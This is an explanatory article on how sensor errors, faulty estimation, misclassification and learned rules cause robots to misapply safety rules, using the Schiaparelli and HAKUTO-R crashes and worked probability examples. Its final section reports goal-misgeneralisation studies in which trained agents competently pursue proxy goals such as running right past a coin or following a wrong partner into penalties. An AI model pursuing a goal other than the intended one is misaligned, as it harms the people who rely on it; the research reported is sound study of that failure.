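# How sensor distortion and internal error lead robots to misapply their governing rules

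## Rules, sensors and the robot's model of its situation

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them. This broad definition includes driverless cars and automated flight controls as well as mechanical arms and walking machines. Engineers constrain a robot with governing rules, which are instructions of the form "in situation S, do or avoid A", such as "stop if a person is ahead" or "cut the engines after touchdown". The robot's software compares these rules with a situation model, the current estimate of the robot's surroundings and its own state, because it cannot compare them with the world directly. If that estimate is wrong, the result can be a rule misapplication, in which a sound rule triggers a harmful action or fails to trigger a necessary one.

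The European Space Agency (ESA) lost a Mars lander, Schiaparelli, to an error of this kind on 19 October 2016. The lander had two reasonable rules for the last stage of its descent. One released the parachute once the altitude fell below a calculated limit. The other switched off the braking thrusters once the lander's energy, a combination of its height and speed, dropped below a threshold.

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* traces the crash to the opening of the parachute, about three minutes after the lander entered the atmosphere. The module rotated faster than its designers had expected, and for a short time the rotation exceeded the range of the inertial measurement unit, the sensor that measures how fast the lander is turning. During this time the sensor was saturated, meaning it could output only its maximum value. The guidance software estimates the lander's orientation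 by adding up its rotation over time, and it kept adding the maximum rate while the module was actually swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was off by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging nearly upside down.

The radar altimeter then measured distance correctly, but the software still calculated the wrong altitude. It converted the distance r along the radar beam into an altitude with h = r cos θ, where θ is the angle between the beam and the vertical. When θ exceeds 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, and so is the altitude. If the beam points straight down from 3.7 km, an error of 165 degrees in θ gives h = 3.7 × cos 165°, or about −3.6 km. Both rules applied at this altitude, which is deep underground. The parachute came off early, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander switched on its ground systems while in free fall from about 3.7 km.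 It hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h.

### From sensor to action

The process that failed on Schiaparelli has the same four steps in other robots. A sensor turns a physical quantity into a number. Estimation software combines such numbers with stored data and past estimates to form the situation model. The governing rule produces a command based on the model, and motors, brakes or thrusters carry it out. Each step can fail. The sensor can give a wrong reading, the software can combine good readings badly, the rule can be the wrong one, and a worn motor can fall short of what the command requires.

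An error in one sensor can also spread to the robot's planner and safety checks. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a mobile robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. The shift makes an obstacle appear farther from the robot's path than it is, so the planner picks a route with too little clearance. When the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and the planner is left with the wrong estimate and no new evidence to correct it. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate offers no protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent checks. A proximity sensor on a different mount might prevent a collision, provided that it covers the right area and the robot can still stop in time. The survey also mentions a real case in San Francisco, where a driverless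 taxi dragged a pedestrian after its software misclassified the situation.

Roboticists have known for decades that sensor errors can lead a robot to the wrong behaviour. In *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot* (1994), Ferrell, who later published as Cynthia Breazeal, described this problem in Hannibal, a six-legged walking robot at MIT. Hannibal's control system was built in layers. Above the hardware, small programs called "virtual sensors" combined raw readings into statements such as "this foot is on the ground". Those statements switched the behaviours in the top layer on and off. Ferrell observed that if the virtual sensors gave incorrect results, the robot would activate the wrong behaviours. This could happen even when the top layer was working correctly.

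False readings that looked normal were hard to detect. Ferrell's software compared each sensor's readings over time with the leg movements that the robot could plausibly make, which exposed many faults. It could not expose a sensor that indicated firm ground while the foot was in a hole, because a leg normally steps on firm ground. To catch such faults, Ferrell added a vote among sensors that measured the same event in different ways. When Ferrell physically disabled sensors in tests, the robot recognised the failures and compensated for them, but the vote helps only while most of the sensors are right.

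### Distorted readings

Sensor distortion is any difference between what a sensor reports and what is there. The main varieties are easiest to see with a simple case, say a warehouse robot with the rule "stop if anything ahead is nearer than half a metre". Let d(t) be the true distance at time t and m(t) the reading. A rough model of a sensor that works imperfectly is

m(t) = d(t − τ) + b + ε(t).

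The last term, ε, is noise, random scatter that differs from one reading to the next and averages to zero. The constant b is bias. A sensor that reads 20 cm too long always lets the robot come within 30 cm of an obstacle before the rule applies. Averaging several readings reduces noise but does not reduce bias. The remaining quantity, τ, is delay. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a wall and its readings are 0.2 seconds old, each one is 20 cm too long, even though it was correct when the sensor took it.

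A delayed observation can mislead a robot even if it was true when made. Yang and colleagues describe a robot that checks a corridor, finds it clear, and sets off just as a person walks in. Programmers know this problem from ordinary software, where a condition can change after a program checks it but before the program relies on it. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that the age of an observation should count from the moment of measurement, because a newly computed estimate may still rest on old data.

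In a dropout, no reading arrives. The consequences depend on how the software handles the gap. A program that treats "no echo" as "nothing there" will drive on. A frozen reading is worse in one respect, because numbers keep arriving. The sensor or its software repeats the last value, so the robot approaches the wall while the reading stays at three metres. False signals come from something other than what the sensor should measure, as when two sonars interfere with each other. Depending on the direction of the error, the warehouse robot carries on when it should stop (a missed stop) or stops when it doesn't need to (a false stop).

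Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, found several of these problems in the records of 445 deployments of Sentry, a deep-sea research robot. Sensors flooded and stopped sending data, or were out of range and left gaps in the navigation. On some dives the navigation sensors stopped providing reasonable data, the vehicle lost all track of its position, and the mission ended. In total, 192 dives (43%) departed from plan in some way, but only 24 (5%) were aborted. Those figures include dives affected by bad weather, planning mistakes and mechanical wear, so distorted sensing accounts for only some of them.

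### Errors inside the machine

An internal fault arises after sensing. *RFM-HRI* (2026), which presents a dataset of failures by a medical robot, distinguishes a fault from the error it causes, which is a change in the robot's internal state, such as a wrong position in the navigation system. The two can last for very different lengths of time. Schiaparelli's sensor was saturated only briefly, but the false attitude stayed in the computer until the end.

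Some internal faults are digital. Suppose the warehouse robot stores an obstacle's distance as 36 cm, in binary 00100100. If radiation or an electrical disturbance flips a single bit, the memory holds 01100100, which is 100 cm, and the robot no longer applies the half-metre rule. Other faults concern objects and places. A tracking program can lose a pedestrian who walks behind a van, so the pedestrian disappears from the situation model. A stale map shows an open aisle where workers put up shelves last week. A robot with a wrong estimate of its own position may stand in the loading bay despite a rule to stay out, because its estimate places it elsewhere.

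A robot's model of its situation includes its own body, and it can be wrong about that as well as about its surroundings. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) examined defects in programs for the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework, and found sixteen that gave the robot an inaccurate perception. Nine concerned its surroundings, such as the depth of the ground, and seven concerned its own pose or joint angles. Sixteen bugs are too few to estimate a rate.

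### When nothing has broken

A robot's model of its situation can also be wrong even when every part works as designed. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system cannot perceive or interpret the situation well enough. In the trials reported in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026), for example, the robot classified doors as open or closed according to whether its laser scanner detected a flat obstacle. A half-open door fits neither category, and the classification became unreliable at intermediate angles. Repairing the scanner would not help, and the paper instead proposes estimating the door's angle as a continuous quantity.

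The Moon lander HAKUTO-R crashed after its software rejected a correct altitude reading. ispace (2023), the Japanese company that operated it, found that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high on the rim of a crater. The software was designed to treat the sensor as failed if a reading was too far from the software's own estimate, so it ignored the altimeter from then on. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

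According to SpaceNews, ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the filter was included to make the control system more robust against a failed sensor. Schiaparelli's software made roughly the opposite error. It also detected a disagreement between its radar and its other measurements, but after five seconds it used the radar anyway, without checking the attitude estimate that was actually at fault. The software in both landers detected that something was wrong but had no way to tell which of two conflicting sources to discard.

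### Three failures that look alike

When a robot does the wrong thing, its rule may be bad, its model of the situation may be false, or its body may have carried out a correct command badly. To separate these cases, let s be the true situation, ŝ the robot's model of it, and R the rule, so that the robot issues the command R(ŝ). If R(s) would have been the right command and R(ŝ) was not, the robot misapplied a sound rule. If R(s) is wrong, the rule is bad, and better sensors will not help. If R(ŝ) was right and the robot still did something else, the fault lies in execution. Schiaparelli misapplied a sound rule, because its thrusters would have kept firing if its altitude estimate had been the true 3.7 km.

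The psychologist James Reason drew much the same distinction for people in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. He separates slips and lapses, in which actions do not go as planned, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is inadequate. Mistakes in applying rules come in three forms. A person may misapply a normally good rule, like the doctor who, during a flu epidemic, treats a feverish child for flu and overlooks the signs of meningitis. A person may apply a bad rule, like the technician whose habit of bending back old wires instead of removing them preceded the Clapham rail disaster. A person may also fail to apply a good rule. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a training outline based on Reason's work, lists "first exceptions" among the causes of misapplication, meaning the first time someone meets an exception to a rule that has always worked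 well. HAKUTO-R's encounter with the crater rim closely fits that description.

The analogy is imperfect, though. Reason classes a train driver's misperception of a red signal as green as a slip, specifically a failure of recognition, whereas a robot that makes the same error is the clearest example of applying a good rule to a situation it has misperceived. For robots, it makes sense to group Reason's recognition failures with misapplied good rules, because the remedy for both is a better situation model.

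Reason, quoted in Darby's *Error Messages* (2014), also held that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips. An experiment with robots points the same way. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm meant to put a disposable water bottle in the bin, and had them bet money on the arm or on a coin toss. When the arm failed to grasp the bottle, viewers' confidence, on a scale from −5 to 5, fell by 3.4 points on average. When it smoothly binned somebody's reusable thermos instead, confidence barely moved, and 42% of viewers thought the arm had succeeded. However, the statistical evidence for a difference between the types of failure was weak after correction for multiple tests. Even a viewer who noticed the error could not have said whether the arm's software had mistaken the thermos for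 a disposable bottle or had a rule to throw away every bottle, and in fact a person was operating the arm by remote control.

Full access to a robot's logs makes its failures easier to diagnose, but diagnosis still takes judgement. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) sorts each failed attempt by the smallest change that would have prevented it: a perception error, a contact error such as a dropped object, incomplete logic, or poor code design. The paper describes these labels as a matter of judgement because a log records what the program measured, not what happened, and its researchers checked examples against video. Some causes could also fit more than one category. The paper counts a fixed matching threshold as poor code design, but such a threshold may well make the robot fail to recognise an object in front of it, which could also be called a perception error.

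Schiaparelli is also a borderline case. The inquiry faulted both the software's handling of saturation and the general robustness of a design that never checked whether a negative altitude was plausible. A rule that lets a lander shut down its thrusters when its estimated altitude is several kilometres below ground is arguably a bad rule. It still passes the thought experiment above, because it gives the right command when the altitude is correct. That shows the error entered through the estimate, but not that the estimate is the only or easiest place to make a repair.

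### Asimov's Three Laws

The most famous rules for robots, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, are fictional, but they depend on the robot's situation model as much as real rules do. Asimov set them out in the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. To apply the first law, a robot must rely on its situation model to recognise a human being and foresee what will harm one. In *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley points out that the law therefore forbids only the harm a robot knows about. A murderer can have a robot add poison to a meal by not telling it that the substance is poison. In "Little Lost Robot", robots make the opposite error and destroy themselves trying to rescue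 people who are in no real danger from radiation.

In other stories, characters change the definitions that the rules use. The inhabitants of the planet Solaria teach their robots that only people who speak with a Solarian accent are human, so the robots can attack everybody else without breaking the first law. This counts as rewriting the rule, rather than giving the robots a false belief about the world, only if the definition of "human" is part of the rule. Engineers face the same question when they set the confidence threshold at which a detector labels a shape "person".

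### Rules that nobody wrote down

In the real cases above, people wrote the rules. Many newer robots learn some or all of their behaviour from examples, which creates further problems, including distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a learned system meets in use and those it was trained on. A vision system trained in bright light may misread the same corridor at dusk, and the robot will then apply a sound stopping rule to the misreading.

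Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem, in which a learned system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Its sensors and its model of the situation may be accurate, so correcting them would not change what it does.

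## How a measurement error becomes a wrong decision under a fixed rule

A fixed rule gives the same command whenever it receives the same model of the situation. Whether an error in that model causes harm depends on the error's size, its duration and which part of the rule uses it. The error can be in a quantity the rule compares with a threshold, the category that decides which rule applies, the robot's estimate of its own state, its memory of earlier detections, or its ranking of several hazards.

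### A distance near the threshold

Suppose a warehouse robot has the rule "stop if a person is nearer than 1.0 m", and a person is standing 0.8 m away. The distance sensor has Gaussian noise, meaning that its errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The robot misses the stop if the reading comes out at 1.0 m or more, which takes an error of at least one standard deviation in the wrong direction:

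P(miss) = P(Z ≥ (1.0 − 0.8) / 0.2) = P(Z ≥ 1) ≈ 15.9%

Here Z is the error in standard deviations. One remedy is to make the robot stop earlier. With a threshold of 1.4 m, a miss requires an error of three standard deviations, but the robot also stops more often for people who are far enough away.

| Robot stops below | Missed stop, person at 0.8 m | False stop, person at 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 15.9% | 0.13% |
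| 1.4 m | 0.13% | 15.9% |

These figures are for a single reading, and a robot takes many. If the errors are independent, the chance of three misses in a row at the original threshold is only 0.4%, so noise alone usually delays a stop without preventing it. Repeated readings also make a false stop more likely. At ten readings per second, the robot takes 600 readings of a person who stays 1.6 m away for a minute. Even if each reading has only a 0.13% chance of causing a false stop, the chance of at least one is about 56%.

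Safety standards build such margins into the rule. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets a minimum distance between person and machine:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the first three terms are the distance the person covers before the robot stops, the distance the robot covers before it reacts, and its stopping distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

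*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes a fast arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.166 m in that time, while the arm moves 0.020 m before it reacts and another 0.050 m as it stops. These distances total 0.236 m, without any allowance for C or Z_d. With the warehouse robot's sensor, an allowance of three standard deviations would add 0.6 m, more than the three distances combined. For a smaller arm with different equipment, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a minimum distance of about 0.8 m.

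### Why averaging can make things worse

Now suppose the warehouse robot's sensor also has a bias of +0.3 m. Readings of the person at 0.8 m then centre on 1.1 m, which is beyond the original threshold, and a robot using a single reading misses the stop 69% of the time. Averaging 16 readings reduces the standard deviation from 0.2 m to 0.2/√16 = 0.05 m but leaves the bias unchanged. The average still centres on 1.1 m, which is now two standard deviations beyond the threshold, so the robot misses the stop more often, 98% of the time.

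Without the bias, averaging would have reduced the misses from 15.9% to about 0.003%. Averaging pulls the result towards the sensor's typical reading, so it reduces misses if that reading is on the correct side of the threshold and increases them if it isn't. With the threshold at 1.4 m, the biased sensor's typical reading is on the correct side again. A single reading then misses 6.7% of the time, and averaging removes nearly all of those misses. A margin therefore protects against bias only if it is larger than the bias, so engineers have to know roughly how large the bias can get. The bias can also change after the factory has calibrated the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists heat among the causes of drifting calibration in radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

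Averaging also adds delay. At 20 readings per second, the average age of 16 readings is about 0.38 seconds, so the robot overestimates the distance to a person approaching at 1.6 m/s by 0.6 m.

### The wrong category

An error in distance changes the robot's decision only if it moves the reading across the threshold. An error of 20 cm makes no difference when the person is 0.3 m or 3 m away. But if a detector labels a person as a box, the robot will not apply a rule about people, however close the person is.

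In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) analyse a car approaching a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. The controller treats the detector's label as true, so the car fails to stop if the detector labels a pedestrian as an object, and stops when it should not if the detector labels an object as a pedestrian.

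Badithela and colleagues calculate how often this happens from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector gives each label to each kind of object. The entry C(y, x) is the share of objects in category x that the detector labels y. When the true category is x, the probability that the car makes a particular move is the sum of C(y, x) over all labels y that lead to that move. Some confusions are therefore harmless, such as mixing up vans and lorries when the rule is to brake for both. They also show that catching as many pedestrians as possible is not always the best way to satisfy the whole specification. A detector tuned for this tends to produce more false stops, which is the same trade-off as moving the threshold from 1.0 to 1.4 m.

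The calculation multiplies the probabilities from one step to the next, which treats the detector's guesses as independent. This is optimistic if odd clothing or low sun causes the same mistake in every image. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, note that a vehicle may also use an object's category to predict where the object will go, and that this kind of misclassification was a factor in the fatal Uber collision in Tempe, Arizona.

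In practice, the two types of error are harder to separate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with distance and speed errors that make a dangerous situation appear safe, because both can keep a car from braking when it should. It groups the opposite errors with false alarms.

### Errors about the robot itself

Many rules use the robot's own speed or position. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, study a car that must stop 5 m behind a stationary vehicle. The car calculates the braking it needs as

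a = v² / (2(d − 5))

where v is its own speed and d is the distance to the vehicle in metres. Because the speed is squared, an underestimate of about 7% reduces the braking by 14%. One might expect the car to overshoot badly, but it passes its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm. It recalculates the formula throughout the approach, and since it is travelling too fast for the remaining distance, the formula demands harder and harder braking. Even if the car always braked at half the required level, it would overshoot by less than 2 m, which still leaves a gap.

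This kind of correction works only if the robot can still change what it is doing. Schiaparelli's altitude error was much larger, but it was also fatal because the lander could not reattach its parachute. Correction also requires brakes that can produce the deceleration the formula requires. Molloy and McDermid therefore include the condition of the brakes among the things a vehicle's model must represent correctly. A robot moving at 2 m/s that can slow down at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop. If wear has halved its braking power, it needs 2 m, and a rule that uses the old value triggers a metre too late.

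### Memory and runs of missed detections

Detectors often miss an object in one image and find it in the next. Driving software therefore uses a tracker, a program that keeps recently detected objects in the situation model for a while after the detector stops reporting them. In the design that Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe, nine missed images in a row do no harm because the tracker fills them in. If the misses continue, the tracker deletes the object and the car behaves as if the road were clear.

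Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested how long a gap in detection a complete driving system could handle without crashing. In a detailed simulator, they hid a stationary car from the tracker for a chosen number of consecutive images, at the worst point in the approach, and ran each length 100 times. The approaching car never crashed with 23 missed images, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in all of them with 27. Their simpler mathematical model had predicted that up to 16 misses would be safe, because the tracker could cover nine and the car could make up for another seven by braking harder. The prediction was cautious because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the gap.

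The limit depends on the situation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also uses a tracker that stops tracking after nine misses, but in its scenario another five misses lead to a crash.

Losing sight of an obstacle for one continuous period does more harm than losing sight of it for the same total time in separate periods. In another of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's calculations, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s. One 2.4-second interruption in braking leads to a collision at 6 m/s. Two separate interruptions must total 4 seconds to cause a collision at the same speed, because the car slows down between them.

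A detector's average miss rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a detector misses 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of 24 in a row is 10⁻²⁴. But a detector that misses one block of 24 images in every 240 has the same average, and in the simulated approach that block could be enough for a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection mattered much more than the share of successful detections in tests with a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as that share rose to about 75%, but further improvement made no difference.

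Losing an object can also delay a robot's response after the object reappears. In highway tests reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead vanished from the situation model for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. One likely reason for the delay is that a new object has no history from which to calculate how fast the gap is closing.

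A longer memory would bridge longer gaps, but the robot would also keep braking for people who had already left.

### Ranking hazards

A robot may detect every hazard and still respond to them in the wrong order. Suppose the warehouse robot gives priority to whatever will hit it first. A person is 2 m ahead and the gap is closing at 1 m/s, so they will collide in 2.0 seconds. A forklift 6.6 m away is approaching from the side at 3 m/s and will reach the robot in 2.2 seconds. The robot should therefore brake for the person. But if it overestimates the forklift's speed by 13%, as 3.4 m/s, it calculates that the forklift will arrive first, in 1.9 seconds. It then speeds up to avoid the forklift and drives towards the person.

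There is no fixed threshold above which an error becomes dangerous, because the closer two hazards are in rank, the smaller the error that can reverse their order. Whether a false stop is harmless also depends on how the hazards rank. Molloy and McDermid give the example of an emergency braking system that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and causes a rear-end collision. In the San Francisco case that Yang and colleagues mention, the driverless taxi pulled over when it should have stayed still.

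### Two detectors with a shared weakness

A common safeguard is to add a second detector and stop if either one reports a person. If each misses 1% of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this argument for driverless cars with separate sensing systems. It puts a human driver's probability of a crash at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If each system is only as good as a human driver, the chance that both fail at once is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

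The argument depends entirely on independence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximate formula for two detectors whose errors are related:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the miss rate of each detector and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for misses that always coincide. If p is 1% and roughly a tenth of the misses share a cause, ρ is 0.1, and the two detectors miss together 0.1 × 1% + 0.01% = 0.11% of the time. That is eleven times the rate for independent detectors. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so somewhat reducing each detector's other misses would barely change it.

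Gottschalk and colleagues measured this correlation in pairs of neural networks that recognised handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, it was between 0.71 and 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, and changing a network's design made little difference. At a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each miss 1% of the time would both miss 0.6% of the time, so the second would prevent fewer than half of the first one's misses. These were simple networks with far higher error rates than a driverless car could tolerate, and both networks in a pair received the same image. A camera and a radar differ much more than these networks did, so their errors may be less correlated. Engineers would still have to prove this, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about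 as much data as testing the whole system directly.

Aircraft engineers look for such weaknesses with common cause analysis. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of an engine that bursts and throws debris into several components at once. Possenti and colleagues describe subtler combinations for sensors on a car. Vibration can shift two sensors relative to each other, so that they place the same object in different positions even though each works normally. If fog also weakens the signals, the mismatch is harder to resolve.

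### Acting on probabilities

The rules so far use a single best estimate and ignore how uncertain it is. A robot can instead keep a belief state, a probability for each situation that it might be in. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe how to update it in two steps. The robot first predicts how the situation may have changed since the last update, and then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

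b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all possible earlier situations s. Here b(s) is the old probability of s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that s turns into s′ after the robot's action a, and P(o | s′) is the chance of observation o if the situation is now s′. The robot then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts with a 20% probability that someone is in the next aisle. Its detector finds a person 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in an empty aisle 5% of the time. If the detector reports nothing, the probability of a person falls to

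(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

A rule that uses only the most likely situation would let the robot drive on, but one that weighs the consequences might stop it. If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a false one, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a person exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The probability here is higher than that, so the robot waits and looks again. If there is a 1% chance that someone has walked into an empty aisle in the meantime, the prediction step raises the probability to 3.5%. A second empty reading lowers it to about 0.4%, and the robot can go.

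Designers can also write the rule itself in terms of probabilities, such as "do not enter unless the chance of a person is below 1%". *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) aims to train agents that obey such constraints. However, Chattopadhayay and Halder note that finding the best action for every possible belief state is intractable in general, so practical planners use approximations.

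The probabilities are also only as accurate as the robot's model of its own sensor. The example treated the two empty readings as independent. If any glare that hid a person from the first reading would also hide them from the second, the second reading added nothing, and the risk was still about 3.5%.

### When the true situation is missing from the model

If a robot's belief state gives a situation zero probability at the start, that probability stays at zero, because each update multiplies the old probability. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Correction of Erroneous State Estimates via Diffusion Bayesian Exploration*, study this problem in a robot that searches for a gas leak. The robot represents its belief as a large set of guesses about where the leak is and gives more weight to those that fit its readings. If all the guesses lie in the wrong part of the site, a simple version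 of this method can never find the leak, however many readings contradict them. Shi and colleagues add a few guesses outside the original area, guided by signs that the readings conflict with the robot's predictions. When the initial assumption was wrong, their method worked much better than the standard remedy of randomly shifting the guesses.

The problem is harder when the robot's designers did not anticipate the true situation. Suppose the warehouse robot's model contains only "clear aisle" and "person standing", but a person is lying on the floor. The scanner returns a low, flat shape. The model assigns this reading a probability of 1% if the aisle is clear, perhaps because of a stray sheet of cardboard, and 0.1% if someone is standing there. Both explanations fit poorly, but "clear aisle" fits ten times better. Starting from even odds, the probability of a clear aisle rises to 91% after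 one such reading and 99% after two.

As with the biased sensor, more evidence makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer. The model gave the first reading a total probability of only 0.55%, which is a warning sign, but rescaling hides this figure. A monitor could raise an alarm when the total probability is very low, though ordinary noise sometimes produces unlikely readings too.

Adding situations to the model helps only as far as designers can list them. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) notes that standard planners of this kind need a specification of all possible states, actions and observations, which restricts them to closed settings. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) proposes that a robot generate hypotheses about what its model lacks, plan with them and test them by acting. This is a reasonable way to find out why a drawer won't open,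 but it is unsafe if the robot has to drive on to find out whether a flat shape on the floor is a person.

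## Rules learned from data: distribution shift and misgeneralisation

A robot trained on examples may have no written rules. Its controller is usually a neural network, a function that uses many adjustable numbers to turn sensor readings into movements. Training changes these numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The robot may then behave as if it followed the rule "stop if a person is ahead", but other rules may fit the same examples equally well.

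Suppose a warehouse robot learns when to stop from recordings in which every person wears a yellow vest. "Stop for people" and "stop for yellow vests" both fit the recordings perfectly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well on the training data and still give different outputs on new data. Which one training produces depends on what the network learns most easily, and partly on chance, such as its random starting values.

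A robot that learns its rules from data can therefore make mistakes because its input is false, because it learned a rule other than the intended one, or for both reasons. The table shows what happens in each case when someone in a dark coat steps in front of the warehouse robot.

| | Learned rule: stop for people (intended) | Learned rule: stop for yellow vests (different) |
|---|---|---|
| **True input** | The robot sees the person and stops. | The robot sees the person clearly and drives on. |
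| **False input** | Glare hides the person, and the robot drives on. | A colour fault makes the coat look yellow, and the robot stops by luck. |

Two of the four robots make the same visible mistake, but removing the glare would help only one of them. In the bottom right cell, the robot's two errors cancel out, so repairing its camera would make it start missing people in dark coats.

In the notation used earlier, a robot that has learned a rule L instead of R issues the command L(ŝ). Correcting its situation model changes the command to L(s), which can still differ from the right command, R(s).

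### Distribution shift

Let x be the input that the robot's sensors deliver, and P(x) the probability of each input. Formally, a distribution shift means that

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x)

The inputs depend both on which situations s occur and on what the sensors report in each of them:

P(x) = Σ P(x | s) P(s)

A move to a new building changes P(s), and a damaged sensor changes P(x | s). Either change shifts the distribution of the network's inputs. Suppose 10% of the scenes in training contain a person and the camera blurs 1% of its images. Clear images of people then make up 9.9% of the input. That share rises to 29.7% if the robot moves to a busier building, where 30% of scenes contain a person. It falls to 5% if the robot stays in the original building but a cracked lens blurs half of its images.

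A sensor fault causes distribution shift only if it was absent in training. A network trained with a range sensor that always reads 20 cm too long can learn to correct for the error, and repairing the sensor would then cause errors in the network's output.

A robot's own behaviour can also cause a shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to chop trees in a simple simulated world where trees grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably required much the same behaviour. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly every tree, then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

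### The coin at the end of the level

The first experiments on goal misgeneralisation used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

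An agent that runs past coins still picks some up by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. A success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of which rule an agent has learned.

Even "run to the end" was ambiguous, because the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin, since its estimates were highest just before the wall.

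In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect unneeded keys before it opened the last chests.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. For a recorded path τ, they calculate p_agt(τ), the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would produce it, and p_dev(τ), the probability that a policy without a goal would. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The test gave the right answers in a small grid world, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger ones.

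Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that applies to any learning system. In the new setting, the system must be capable of the intended task but behave in a way that fits some other task. It counts as capable if a little further training would make it do the intended task well. The definition does not require the network to contain an explicit goal.

One of their experiments shows the effects of a false input and a wrong learned goal in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view intact but gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it moved around competently but followed the partner into repeated penalties, and scored worse than if it had done nothing.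 The agent's input included its rewards, so it had evidence of its mistakes.

Both papers found that more varied training helped. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was what they needed to vary. A developer who hasn't noticed that everyone in the recordings wears a vest wouldn't know to add recordings of people without one.

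### Causal confusion

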